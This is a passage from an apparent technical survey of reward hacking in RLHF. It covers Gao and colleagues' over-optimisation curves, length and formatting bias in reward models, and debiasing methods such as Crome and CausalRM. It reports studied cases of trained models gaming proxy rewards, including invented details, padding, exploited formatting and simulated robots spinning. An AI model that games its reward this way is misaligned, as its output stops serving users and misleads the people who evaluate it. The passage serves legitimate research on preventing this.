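Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the single number with a probability distribution over the possible rewards r. They derive an effective reward for training with a KL penalty, whose pessimistic form is

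−β ln(average of exp(−r/β)).

The optimistic formula replaces both minus signs with plus signs. Suppose one answer has a certain reward of 0.7, while another is equally likely to have a reward of 0.4 or 1.0. Ordinary training on the average reward treats them the same. At β = 0.5, the pessimistic formula gives the uncertain answer an effective reward of 0.61, and the optimistic formula gives it 0.79. At β = 0.1, the pessimistic value falls to 0.47, and it approaches the worst case, 0.4, as β goes to zero.

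Some earlier methods train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and combine their scores. One takes the average, another takes the lowest score, and a third subtracts a penalty for disagreement. Hahami and colleagues show that all three are limits or approximations of the pessimistic formula, so choosing between them is partly a matter of how cautious to be.

Filtering can use the same idea. A reward model may be accurate only on typical answers, so best-of-n can select an unusual answer that the reward model overrates. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes subtracting a multiple of an uncertainty estimate from each score before choosing the winner. The estimate should be small for typical answers and large for unusual ones. The experiments compare selection by the reward model alone, by the uncertainty penalty alone and by both together, on two sets of mathematics problems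 and a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

Other methods change the training itself. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses group relative policy optimisation, an algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Its reward model outputs an uncertainty estimate with each score, and answers with more uncertain scores have less influence on the update. This avoids the extra computation of running an ensemble.

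*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) combines two sources of uncertainty: disagreement within an ensemble and disagreement among the human annotators. The method was compared with nine others and, in the most favourable comparison, reduced incidents of reward hacking by 93.6%. The tests used simple decision problems and simulated robot control, not language models.

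Pessimism guards against a reward model that overrates unfamiliar answers, but it makes the problem worse if raters underrate them. Treating disagreement among annotators as a reason for caution is especially risky in that case, because the sound answers in the constructed example are the ones raters disagree about.

In the same example, a single verdict on a sound answer has a standard deviation of 0.46, compared with 0.22 for a polished answer. If the developer subtracts half the standard deviation from each score, the polished answers' lead over the sound ones grows from 0.25 to 0.37. Training at β = 0.25 then gives an average approval chance of 0.77, and 56% of the answers are correct. When the model is trained to the same average approval chance without the subtraction, 59% of the answers are correct.

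A developer could avoid this drawback and still protect against odd answers by applying caution only to uncertainty about what raters would say, not to known disagreement among them. That would leave the scores in this example unchanged, since the approval chances are known exactly. But it would not correct the raters' preference for polish, because the reward model has no uncertainty about that preference.

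## Best-of-n and reinforcement learning compared on reward models

The examples so far use assumed numbers. In October 2022, two months before Shlegeris's post, Gao and colleagues published measurements of what happens to a true score when best-of-n or reinforcement learning raises a proxy for it. The commenters on the post knew the paper but disagreed about what it had found.

Human ratings would have cost too much for an experiment of this size, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of the true value. This *gold* model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They held back 10% of the labels for testing and trained proxy reward models on the rest. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion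 parameters, so they were all smaller than the gold model and made mistakes in predicting which answer it would score higher.

The base models were GPT-3 models with 1.2 or 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on demonstrations written by people. The researchers used proximal policy optimisation for reinforcement learning and added a KL penalty in only one set of runs.

### Two curves

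Under both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues described the gold score R with two formulas, in which d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model:

Best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

Each method has its own values of a and b. R rises more steeply at first when a is larger and starts to fall earlier when b is larger. It is measured in standard deviations of the gold score and is zero for the base model. R peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning.

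The values in this table are invented to show the shapes of the curves, with a = 0.8 and b = 0.16 for best-of-n, and a = 0.6 and b = 0.24 for reinforcement learning.

| KL from base model, in nats | Draws needed for best-of-n | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 150 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.96 | 1.01 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0.64 | 1.07 |
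| 25 | 200 billion | 0 | 1.07 |
| 100 | out of reach | – | 0.47 |

With these values, best-of-n peaks at 1.0 after 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 draws, and reinforcement learning peaks at 1.08 after 20 nats.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000. They ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 only afterwards, and the formula predicted the results well. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to the base model, where its slope is infinite.

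Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. More data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The larger base model started from a higher gold score and so gained less from optimisation, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller model's.

Later work gives little support to the idea that the two formulas reflect two different mechanisms. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The formula fitted well, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well.

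Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate how much collecting fresh labels during training helps. If a and b stay the same and the distances of the rounds add up, splitting a run of length d into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, adds b·d·ln k to the final gold score. In the invented example, splitting the 25-nat run into two rounds raises the score from 1.07 to 1.90. New labels correct errors that appear as the outputs move away from the old training data, but they don't change the a term. The estimate must fail once the rounds become short enough, because the predicted gain grows without limit as k increases.

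### Equal proxy scores

Testing davidad's claim requires comparing the two methods at equal proxy scores. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning then gave similar but not identical gold scores. Early on, reinforcement learning needed a higher proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but its gold score later peaked higher. This is slight evidence for davidad's claim when optimisation is mild and against it when optimisation is strong.

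It also rules out the extreme version of Jenner's worry in this setting. If training had shifted only the proxy, as in his pair, the gold score would have stayed at zero from the start.

The two methods differed much more in KL divergence. Best-of-n searches close to the base model, whereas each step of reinforcement learning starts from the model the previous step produced. Without a penalty, the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL is a poor way to compare how much different methods optimise. A model can change in ways that affect neither score but still increase its KL divergence from the base model.

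In the discussion under his post, Buck Shlegeris cited the similar proxy–gold relationship for best-of-n and reinforcement learning, though he doubted that he or davidad would treat it as much evidence about the long term. LawrenceC added that at equal proxy scores, the model trained with reinforcement learning has significantly more KL divergence. Davidad answered that this would not be true with a penalty on the total distance from the base model, but he later withdrew that comment. LawrenceC pointed out that the runs with a penalty still had much more KL than best-of-n at a given proxy score.

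The penalty did surprisingly little to improve the gold score, which depended only on how far the model had moved. A larger penalty made training settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping early would. At any given distance, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score, widening the gap between them. Before the gold score peaks, a penalised model therefore has a lower gold score than an unpenalised one with the same proxy score, because it has moved less far to reach that proxy score.

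Gao and colleagues warned that this finding might depend heavily on their training settings. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* contradicts it, saying that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance.

### Why this did not settle the argument

The fall in gold score under best-of-n cannot be causal Goodhart, by Garrabrant's test. If reinforcement learning produces much the same fall, the simplest explanation is that both falls have the same cause. Gao and colleagues thought the fall was mainly extremal Goodhart, because the optimised answers had moved outside the range on which the proxy was trained. In their example, a proxy learns from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keeps rewarding length after it stops helping.

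This is evidence against training causing a large additional harm, but it could still cause a small one. The curves do not show whether the wider gap early in reinforcement learning is a causal effect or has some other source.

A more serious limitation is that the gold model is also a proxy for human judgement. It was trained on human ratings, so if raters liked confident confabulations, it probably scores them highly too. The experiment therefore does not test davidad's worry about the human ratings themselves.

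One riddle in the paper shows that the gold model can misjudge answers. When asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the base model gave "A sponge" as its best-of-10 answer, with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 1,000 described a tornado. The proxy rated it much higher than the sponge, but its gold score was −0.34, the expected pattern of over-optimisation. The best of 30,000 described a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Scores for single questions are noisy, and the fitted curves average over many of them, but averaging would not remove a bias that the gold model has across all questions.

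The extra KL divergence from reinforcement learning reflects changes to the model's answers that best-of-n did not make and that barely affected the gold score. These changes may have been harmless, or they may have affected something people care about that the gold model does not measure.

### Over-optimisation by selection alone

Later work has studied best-of-n by itself. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, define a *hacking threshold*, the amount of selection beyond which the true reward falls while the proxy reward and the KL divergence keep rising. They propose an algorithm, HedgeTune, that finds the threshold and stops there, but it needs some answers whose true reward is known.

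Their main theorem states that, for any bounded, non-negative true reward, the average true reward either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once as selection gets stronger. This claim is too broad. Suppose an answer is good if its proxy score is between the 80th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and worthless otherwise. The chance of getting a good answer is 10% for a single draw, 28% for best-of-7, 5% for best-of-45 and 63% for best-of-1,000, so it changes direction twice. For best-of-n, the theorem holds if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy rank rises.

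The example also shows that the whole best-of-n curve follows from how true quality varies with proxy rank in the base distribution. *Whether or Where?* (2026) studies this relationship directly within a fixed pool of candidates.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-n can fall short of the best available policy by at least about 0.17 × ε × √n, where ε is the size of the reward model's error. Taking a hundred times as many draws makes this lower bound ten times as large. The bound comes from a case constructed for the proof, so it doesn't estimate the loss with a typical reward model.

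Measured losses depend on the reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models by using each to select from up to 405 answers. The standard model's selections had the highest scores of the three from the model that selected them, but the lowest from a separate gold model.

### Selection and the ideal result of training

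Other comparisons replace reinforcement learning with the ideal result of penalised training. Khalaf and colleagues do this with *Best-of-Poisson*, which is best-of-n with a random number of draws. If the proxy scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of Best-of-Poisson is within 0.007 nats of that of the penalised optimum with the same average score. Converting scores to ranks spreads them evenly, but penalised training on raw scores can give quite different results, as in LawrenceC's example of one bad sentence in a million.

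Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' design with newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. For each of 128 test questions, they drew 8,192 answers from the base model. They either took the best of n or weighted each answer by exp(score/β), which approximates the penalised optimum.

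One theoretical estimate is that the highest achievable gold score grows with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. M comparisons can cover at most 2M answers, so the data give no reason to prefer any answer outside that set, and the best of 2M normally distributed values is about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above average. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40%. A developer with little data should therefore stop optimising early, whichever method they use.

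The prediction fitted both methods about equally well. For the smallest proxy, trained on labels without noise, it explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score under best-of-n and 99.1% under reweighting. For the largest, the figures were 97.2% and 97.0%. A formula using ln M without the square root fitted nearly as well for the smallest proxy, so the exact shape is uncertain.

This comparison is good evidence that a filter and a perfectly trained model respond to data in the same way. It cannot show causal Goodhart, because both methods chose from the same 8,192 answers and nobody trained a policy. Aouad and colleagues list tests that train a policy as future work.

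When neither method changes the underlying answers, which answers the proxy misjudges can matter more than which method is used. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates this exactly for a small set of possible outputs, where the base model's true reward is 0.31. If the proxy overrates rare, bad outputs, the penalised optimum's true reward rises to 0.67 and then falls to 0.40 as optimisation gets stronger. If the proxy's largest error is on an output that is already common, the penalised optimum and best-of-n both have a lower true reward than the base model. This supports Shlegeris's point about the joint distribution of score and true value, though the calculation does not represent how a neural network learns.

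### Trained models and filters on the same proxies

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained policies and ran best-of-n with the same proxies. They used small models from the Qwen and Llama families as policies and proxies, in all four combinations. The gold score was the average of the scores from two 8-billion-parameter reward models. To check it, they compared it with the judgements of language models from another family, which agreed with it on about 86% of pairs.

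After 600 steps of reinforcement learning with a small KL penalty, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. This share grew during training, in one run from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. The gold score in that run stopped improving after step 370. In the plain Gaussian pair, selection loses the same 20% however strong it is, so noise of that kind cannot explain the increase.

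The gold score levelled off instead of collapsing, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty. In an exploratory run with a weaker penalty, the score fell 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 under stronger penalties. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty works like early stopping, since stopping early would also keep the gold score near its peak.

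The researchers removed one feature at a time from the answers and rescored them to find out where the unmatched gains came from. When a Qwen policy trained against a Qwen proxy, formatting accounted for 35% of the unmatched gain by step 600. Best-of-n showed no such effect with up to 256 answers to choose from.

Training raised the proxy in a way that filtering did not, which is consistent with davidad's prediction, but the filter may have applied too little optimisation pressure to reach the same exploit. Best-of-256 stays within 4.5 nats of the base model, and the trained policy showed the effect only later in training. At step 100, formatting's share was still −20%, so the gold models rewarded it more than the proxy did. Jenner's first objection in 2022 was that filtering might seem safer because it optimises less strongly.

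Wang and colleagues also asked the base and trained models ordinary factual questions and questions about things that do not exist, such as invented studies, laws and towns.

| Policy and proxy | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about things that do not exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen, trained on Qwen proxy | 35% | 10% | 97% |
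| Qwen, trained on Llama proxy | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama, before training | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama, trained on Qwen proxy | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama, trained on Llama proxy | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Correct answers became less common in all four cases, although the average gold score on ordinary prompts did not collapse. The Qwen proxy had scored invented details above honest admissions of uncertainty from the start, so a filter using it would probably also have favoured invented details. As in Wei and colleagues' courtroom experiment, training followed a bad correlation that already existed.

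The proxies also failed to penalise answers that agreed with a user's wrong suggestion. These answers received about the same proxy score as answers that did not agree, though their gold score was 0.4 to 1.4 standard deviations lower. Training hardly changed how often the models agreed with such suggestions. This fits Marks's account, in which reinforcement learning strengthens whatever causes a high score and does not change what has no effect on it.

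The Qwen policy trained on the Llama proxy is harder to explain by selection. That proxy gave the base model's answers the same average score whether they invented details or admitted uncertainty, so filtering should have made little difference to how often the model invented things. Yet training cut the rate of invention from 83% to 17%, because the policy had learned to tell users how to look things up instead of answering. The training prompts rarely included questions without an answer, so the policy probably learned to do this on other prompts and generalised. This behaviour helped on questions about things that do not exist but halved the number of correct answers on ordinary ones. Filtering cannot transfer behaviour between prompts, because it scores each answer to each question separately. Wang and colleagues did not test a filtered model on these questions, so the contrast with filtering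 is inferred from the proxy's scores.

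## Answer length and other features that reward models mistake for quality

Surface features such as formatting, which one of Wang and colleagues' trained models learned to exploit, can raise a reward model's score. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also lists paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words repeated from the question. Length is the clearest candidate for causal Goodhart. Longer answers tend to be better in the data, so a reward model learns to score them higher, and training can then make answers longer without making them better.

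```
               ┌──► quality (V) ──┐
effort (Z) ────┤                  ├──► predicted reward (U)
               └──► length (L) ───┘
```

In this graph, an author who makes more effort writes an answer that is both better and longer. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, simulated a similar case in which a hidden variable affected both content quality and length, and people's preferences depended only on content. An ordinary regression of preferences on length and a noisy measure of content gave length a weight of about 0.53. A second model first removed the parts of the content measure and the preferences that length could predict, and it gave length a weight of about zero.

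The weight of 0.53 is not a mistake if the aim is to predict preferences, because length provides extra information about quality when the measure of content is noisy. Whether length should count depends on how the developer will use the score. Suppose quality and length each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.6, and the reward model measures quality with an error that varies as much as quality itself. The best linear estimate of quality is then 0.39 times the measurement plus 0.37 times the length. This estimate has a correlation of 0.78 with quality, compared with 0.71 for one that ignores length. If the developer selects the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers, its quality is on average 2.53 standard deviations above the mean when the estimate includes length and 2.29 when it does not.

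Training that only pads the answers raises the score by 0.37 points for each standard deviation of added length but leaves quality at zero. Its score matches the filter's average of 2.53 once answers are 6.9 standard deviations longer. The length term therefore helps a filter but harms a training run, as davidad's argument implies, provided that length and quality are correlated among answers to the same question.

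### Length in training runs from 2023

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the gain from RLHF came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets: WebGPT (long answers to general questions), Stack (technical questions from Stack Exchange) and RLCD (conversations). A panel of 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models judged the results.

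| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the preferences | Human labellers | Upvotes | Generated automatically |
| Pairs in which the longer answer is preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate against the starting model, trained on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
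| Win rate, trained on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of 8 answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

To find how much of the reward gain was not due to length, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the reward before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, almost all the gain disappeared. On WebGPT and Stack, few answers from before training were similar in length to those from after it, so they repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as large, which kept the lengths closer. The shares of the gain not due to length were then 15.1%, 56.5% and 19.1%. These figures are based on the reward model's score, so they show how training raised the proxy but not how it affected the true value.

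Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that gave the highest reward to answers of a target length (156 tokens on WebGPT) and less to shorter or longer ones. The simulated annotators liked the resulting models about as much as those trained on the learned reward. Training on length alone seems to have improved the answers in some way beyond making them longer, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave even longer answers on WebGPT and RLCD, and the annotators hardly preferred those, if at all.

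Training on length gave better results than filtering on length, the opposite of what davidad predicted. The comparison is rough, because the formula stopped rewarding length beyond the target and the filter did not. The KL penalty also seems to have mattered, since without it the win rates on WebGPT and RLCD fell to 53% and 51%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, which the starting model would rarely write, and so led to more descriptive answers.

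The longest-of-eight result also shows that length did not indicate quality among answers to the same WebGPT question, at least in these annotators' judgement. Filtering with the reward model would have tended to select long answers too, because its score had a correlation of 0.72 with length among eight answers to the same WebGPT prompt. Some of the harm from length bias would therefore have occurred under filtering, and that part is not causal Goodhart.

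The reward models relied on length far more than the data justified. On WebGPT, always choosing the longer answer agrees with the labellers only 55.7% of the time, and the reward model agreed with them 61.5% of the time. Singhal and colleagues tracked the model's confidence on each training pair and found that it stayed close to zero for most pairs. Its confident predictions mostly favoured the longer answer, including most of those that were wrong. The model had learned the easy rule of preferring longer answers from a few pairs, and had learned little from the rest.

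They also tried several ways to reduce the bias. A larger KL penalty, a length penalty, rescaled rewards and a rule that skipped long outputs all left answers longer than before training, and some of these runs failed to raise the reward. Balancing the preference data, so that the longer answer won as often as the shorter one, had mixed results. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation between length and reward stayed at 0.62. On Stack, however, the trained model's answers were shorter than the starting model's, at 148 tokens, and annotators preferred them to the answers of the model trained in the standard way 57% of the time. Reward models can therefore learn signs of quality other than length when the data contain them.

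Some developers now train reward models to have no length bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that some of these models had overcorrected. In one case, a further correction increased the correlation between length and reward from 0.37 to 0.44.

### Accurate reward models that teach the wrong behaviour

A reward model can also learn the wrong features from a large training set with no errors. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed this with simulated robots. In each task they knew the true reward and used it to label 52,326 pairs of robot movements. They trained a reward model on the labels, then trained one robot on the reward model and another on the true reward.

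| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success when trained on the reward model | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The training algorithm was not at fault, because the reward model scored the unsuccessful robots higher than the successful ones.

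In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun very fast. Speed had no effect on the true reward, but the two were slightly correlated in the training data, so the reward model assigned a small reward to speed. The robot could spin far faster than anything in the data, and at those speeds the reward for speed outweighed the reward for reaching the target. This failure is causal because the robot raised its score through a feature that does not affect the true value, and extremal because it did so by going outside the range of the training data. When the researchers removed the irrelevant inputs, the robot performed much better.

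The feeding failure is instead an example of extremal Goodhart, because the reward model used a relevant feature in the wrong formula. The distance between spoon and mouth matters, but in nearly all the training data the spoon approached from the front. The reward model learned to reward a lower *signed* distance, which keeps falling as the spoon moves past the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon behind the person's head. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help.

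Hiding a relevant input also did harm. When the reward model could not observe the food, the robot learned to bring the spoon to the mouth but not to keep the food on it, and success fell from 97% to 4%. A robot with the same limited view succeeded 99% of the time when it trained on the true reward, so the view contained enough information to do the task but not enough to learn the reward.

A reward model's accuracy on new pairs was a poor predictor of the resulting behaviour. With noisy labels, some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the robot for leaving the range of the training data, but it exploited the penalised reward too and performed even worse.

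### Training on edited answers

One response is to edit answers so that the reward model sees what changes when a single feature changes. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, do this in a method called Crome. They divide the features of an answer into *causal attributes*, such as factual accuracy and relevance, and *spurious attributes*, such as length and formatting, which go with preferences in the data but do not determine quality. The method has five steps:

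1. A language model lists the causal attributes that matter for the task.
2. The language model rewrites an answer to make it worse on one attribute, or rewrites a weaker answer to make it better, and changes as little else as possible. The version that is better on that attribute counts as the preferred answer.
3. The researchers take pairs of answers, both edited and original, and attach each pair to an unrelated question. Neither answer is now any use, so they label the pair a tie.
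4. They keep the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is unsure or wrong.
5. They train the final reward model on the original preferences and the new pairs together.

Let Δ be the score of the first answer minus the score of the second. For an ordinary preference or a quality edit, where the first answer is the better one, the loss is the usual −ln σ(Δ). For a tie, it is

−½ [ln σ(Δ) + ln σ(−Δ)],

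which is lowest when the scores are equal. (The paper's printed formula has an extra minus sign that would favour large gaps, but its text makes the intention clear.) At Δ = 0, both losses are 0.69. At Δ = 2, the preference loss falls to 0.13 and the tie loss rises to 1.13.

Adding facts to an answer usually makes it longer, so the quality edits alone could teach the reward model to prefer length. The unrelated questions counter this by requiring the model to score the same long and short answers equally when both are off-topic. The model therefore cannot learn to reward length for every question.

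But length could still earn points whenever an answer is relevant. A reward model that multiplied relevance by length would score the longer, improved answer higher on the original question and give both answers zero on the unrelated one. Edits that change only irrelevant features would rule this out, and Srivastava and colleagues tested two kinds. One paraphrases an answer, and the other rewrites the worse answer of a pair to match the content of the better one while keeping its own style. Both produce pairs of answers that should tie on the original question. However, a rewrite meant to change only style may also change content.

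The results fit this account of the trade-off. Using unrelated questions gave the best accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Matching the content gave the best accuracy on reWordBench, which rewords such pairs without changing their meaning.

With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that compares answers in pairs, the main version of Crome scored 87.8% on RewardBench. Standard training scored 81.2%, and RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs, scored 82.5%. The largest gain over RRM was in safety, from 74.7% to 87.1%. Robustness improved less, as Crome lost 19.8% of its accuracy when the wording changed, while RRM lost 21.5%.

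Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward models for best-of-n selection and had GPT-4 judge the chosen answers. With four answers per prompt, Crome's choice beat the standard model's in 28% of comparisons, lost in 14%, and tied in the rest. With 32 answers, it won 45% and lost 22%. Crome kept its advantage as selection got stronger, but we cannot tell from best-of-n results whether it prevents causal Goodhart.

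### Separating features inside the reward model

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, change the reward model's internal representation of answers rather than the answers themselves. Their method, CausalRM, splits the list of numbers that represents an answer into a causal part and a non-causal part, and uses only the causal part to compute the score. A second predictor is trained to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part, but its training signal to the rest of the network is reversed, so the network is trained to make those predictions fail. Two further training terms limit how much information each part can hold and ensure that the original representation can be rebuilt from both parts together.

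Yang and colleagues trained policies with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where the share of correct final answers measures the true value directly. On the main test problems, accuracy was 66.9% before reinforcement learning, 67.8% with a standard reward model and 74.0% with CausalRM. The best competing method reached 72.5%. On the harder of the two sets of problems, training with the standard reward model lowered accuracy from 53.3% to 50.1%, while CausalRM raised it to 56.1%. In open-ended dialogue, another language model preferred the CausalRM policy's answers in 55% of comparisons and the standard policy's in 12%.

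CausalRM's scores hardly varied with solution length on the mathematics problems. The other reward models gave longer solutions *lower* scores, the opposite of the bias Singhal and colleagues found. A standard length penalty would therefore have made these models' bias worse.

In another test, the researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. When only one answer in a pair had the phrase, that answer was the preferred one 94% of the time. They then tested the reward models on pairs where the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected answers. The standard model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than when it had trained on clean data, and CausalRM's was 1.7 points lower.

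This result is surprisingly good, because the training objective contains nothing to mark the phrase as irrelevant. A feature that predicts preferences reduces the loss if it is in the causal part and increases it if it is in the non-causal part, whether or not it affects quality. The objective alone should therefore put the phrase in the causal part. The limit on information may have kept it out, but the same limit could also exclude a real but weak sign of quality.

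In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the prompt to separate the features of an answer that respond to the request from those that are only style. They collected four answers to each of 20,000 prompts and trained a simple decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from any one of its answers. The four answers respond to the same request but differ in style, so the decoder learns to use what they share. Its error on a new answer measures how far that answer strays from the request.

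The decoder's error was lower for an original answer than for a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time. But the error predicted which of two answers people had preferred no better than chance, and Lu and colleagues use it only to adjust the training of an ordinary reward model. By their analysis, the learned score is the ordinary score minus a multiple of the error.

This raised a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%. In tests comparing a lengthened answer with a shortened version of it, the standard reward model scored the shorter one higher only 25% of the time, and the adjusted model did so 48% of the time, close to an even split. Under best-of-eight, the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 rose only slightly, from 48.3% to 49.9%, and the chosen answers were about 3% shorter.

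Lu and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in the method. First, it can penalise safe behaviour, because a refusal strays from a harmful request. They switch the adjustment off in extreme cases, but accuracy on safety still fell from 89.7% to 88.2%. Second, it can miss false answers that stay on topic. The impressive confabulation that worried davidad would probably have a low error, because it responds to exactly what the user asked.

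### Pressure that moves to another feature

Training could exploit many features of a reward model, so blocking one may lead it to exploit another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found this in *Reward Bias Substitution* when they trained a small Llama model against an existing reward model and subtracted points for every 100 tokens in an answer. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and gave fewer correct answers to open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the length penalty, both confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

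Lamparth and colleagues also prove that developers cannot use a score calculated on a fixed set of answers to tell whether such corrections succeed, move the bias elsewhere or make the true reward worse. This holds even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer in the set, because the set does not show which new answers the model will write once it trains on the corrected reward.

RewardBench is a fixed set, so Crome's and the decoder's gains on it are weak evidence about training. The CausalRM experiments show that accuracy on a fixed set can be misleading. One competing reward model was almost as accurate as the standard one on the main mathematics test (66.1% against 67.9%), but the policy trained on it got only 48.0% of final answers right, compared with 67.8% for the policy trained on the standard model. CausalRM's own result in mathematics is stronger evidence than a benchmark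 score because it is based on how many answers trained policies got right.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections for reward model biases and found that none came with the evidence needed to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it elsewhere. They recommend optimising at least two different models against the corrected reward, by best-of-n or by training, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. Tests for causal Goodhart need to include training, not just best-of-n.

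### Who decides which features are causes

All these methods must distinguish causes of quality from features that merely accompany it, but preference data cannot fully show which are which. If every good answer in the data is long, a reward model that rewards length and one that rewards quality fit the data equally well. Crome relies on a language model to name the causes. Lu and colleagues assume that style is unrelated to the request, although a request for a detailed essay calls for a long answer. CausalRM does not require anyone to name the causes, but its objective separates features by how well they predict preferences.

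Length is hard to classify because it can both contribute to an answer's quality and merely correlate with it. An explanation may need more words to include a necessary step, in which case length is part of how the answer improves. A reward model that ignored everything connected with length would penalise that step or fail to reward it.

A feature can also affect approval without affecting the true value, which is a harder problem. Suppose labellers like long answers for their own sake. The graph then has an arrow from length to human approval, as well as the one to predicted reward. Fokoué suggests assigning response templates at random, so that format varies independently of content. An experiment that padded answers at random in the same way would find that padding raises approval, because length would be a real cause of approval. A reward model that captured the causes of approval perfectly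 would have to reward length, and training could still add length without adding quality.

Srivastava and colleagues define causal attributes partly as those whose effect on the reward should stay the same if different people labelled the answers. This excludes the habits of one group of labellers, but not a bias that nearly everyone shares, such as the preference for familiar text.

Crome does have one advantage over relying on labellers alone. When a language model is told to add an error to a correct answer, the researchers know which version is worse even if no labeller would have noticed, so the reward model can learn to penalise errors that labellers miss. This works only if the original answer was correct and the language model is able to produce a real error. On questions the language model can't answer reliably, the edited pairs may train the reward model to score one false answer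 above another. The training data also still contains the original preferences, including the labellers' mistakes.

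## Traffic, epidemic and insulin simulations

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking as what happens when a proxy correlates with the true value in ordinary behaviour, but optimising the proxy makes the true value worse than it was before. This definition does not require anyone to know which features cause quality. They tested it mainly in simulators of road traffic, an epidemic and diabetes treatment, where a formula gives the true value.

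In these simulators, a *policy* chooses an action in each situation, and the action affects which situations come next. For a language model, the situation is the prompt, the action is the answer, and the *base policy* is the base model.

### Two definitions of reward hacking

An earlier definition, from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, is much stricter. Let J(π, U) be the average proxy reward of a policy π, and J(π, V) its average true reward. The proxy is *hackable* if there are any two policies π and π′ for which

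J(π, U) > J(π′, U) but J(π, V) < J(π′, V).

In other words, some change to the policy would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward, even if training would never make that change.

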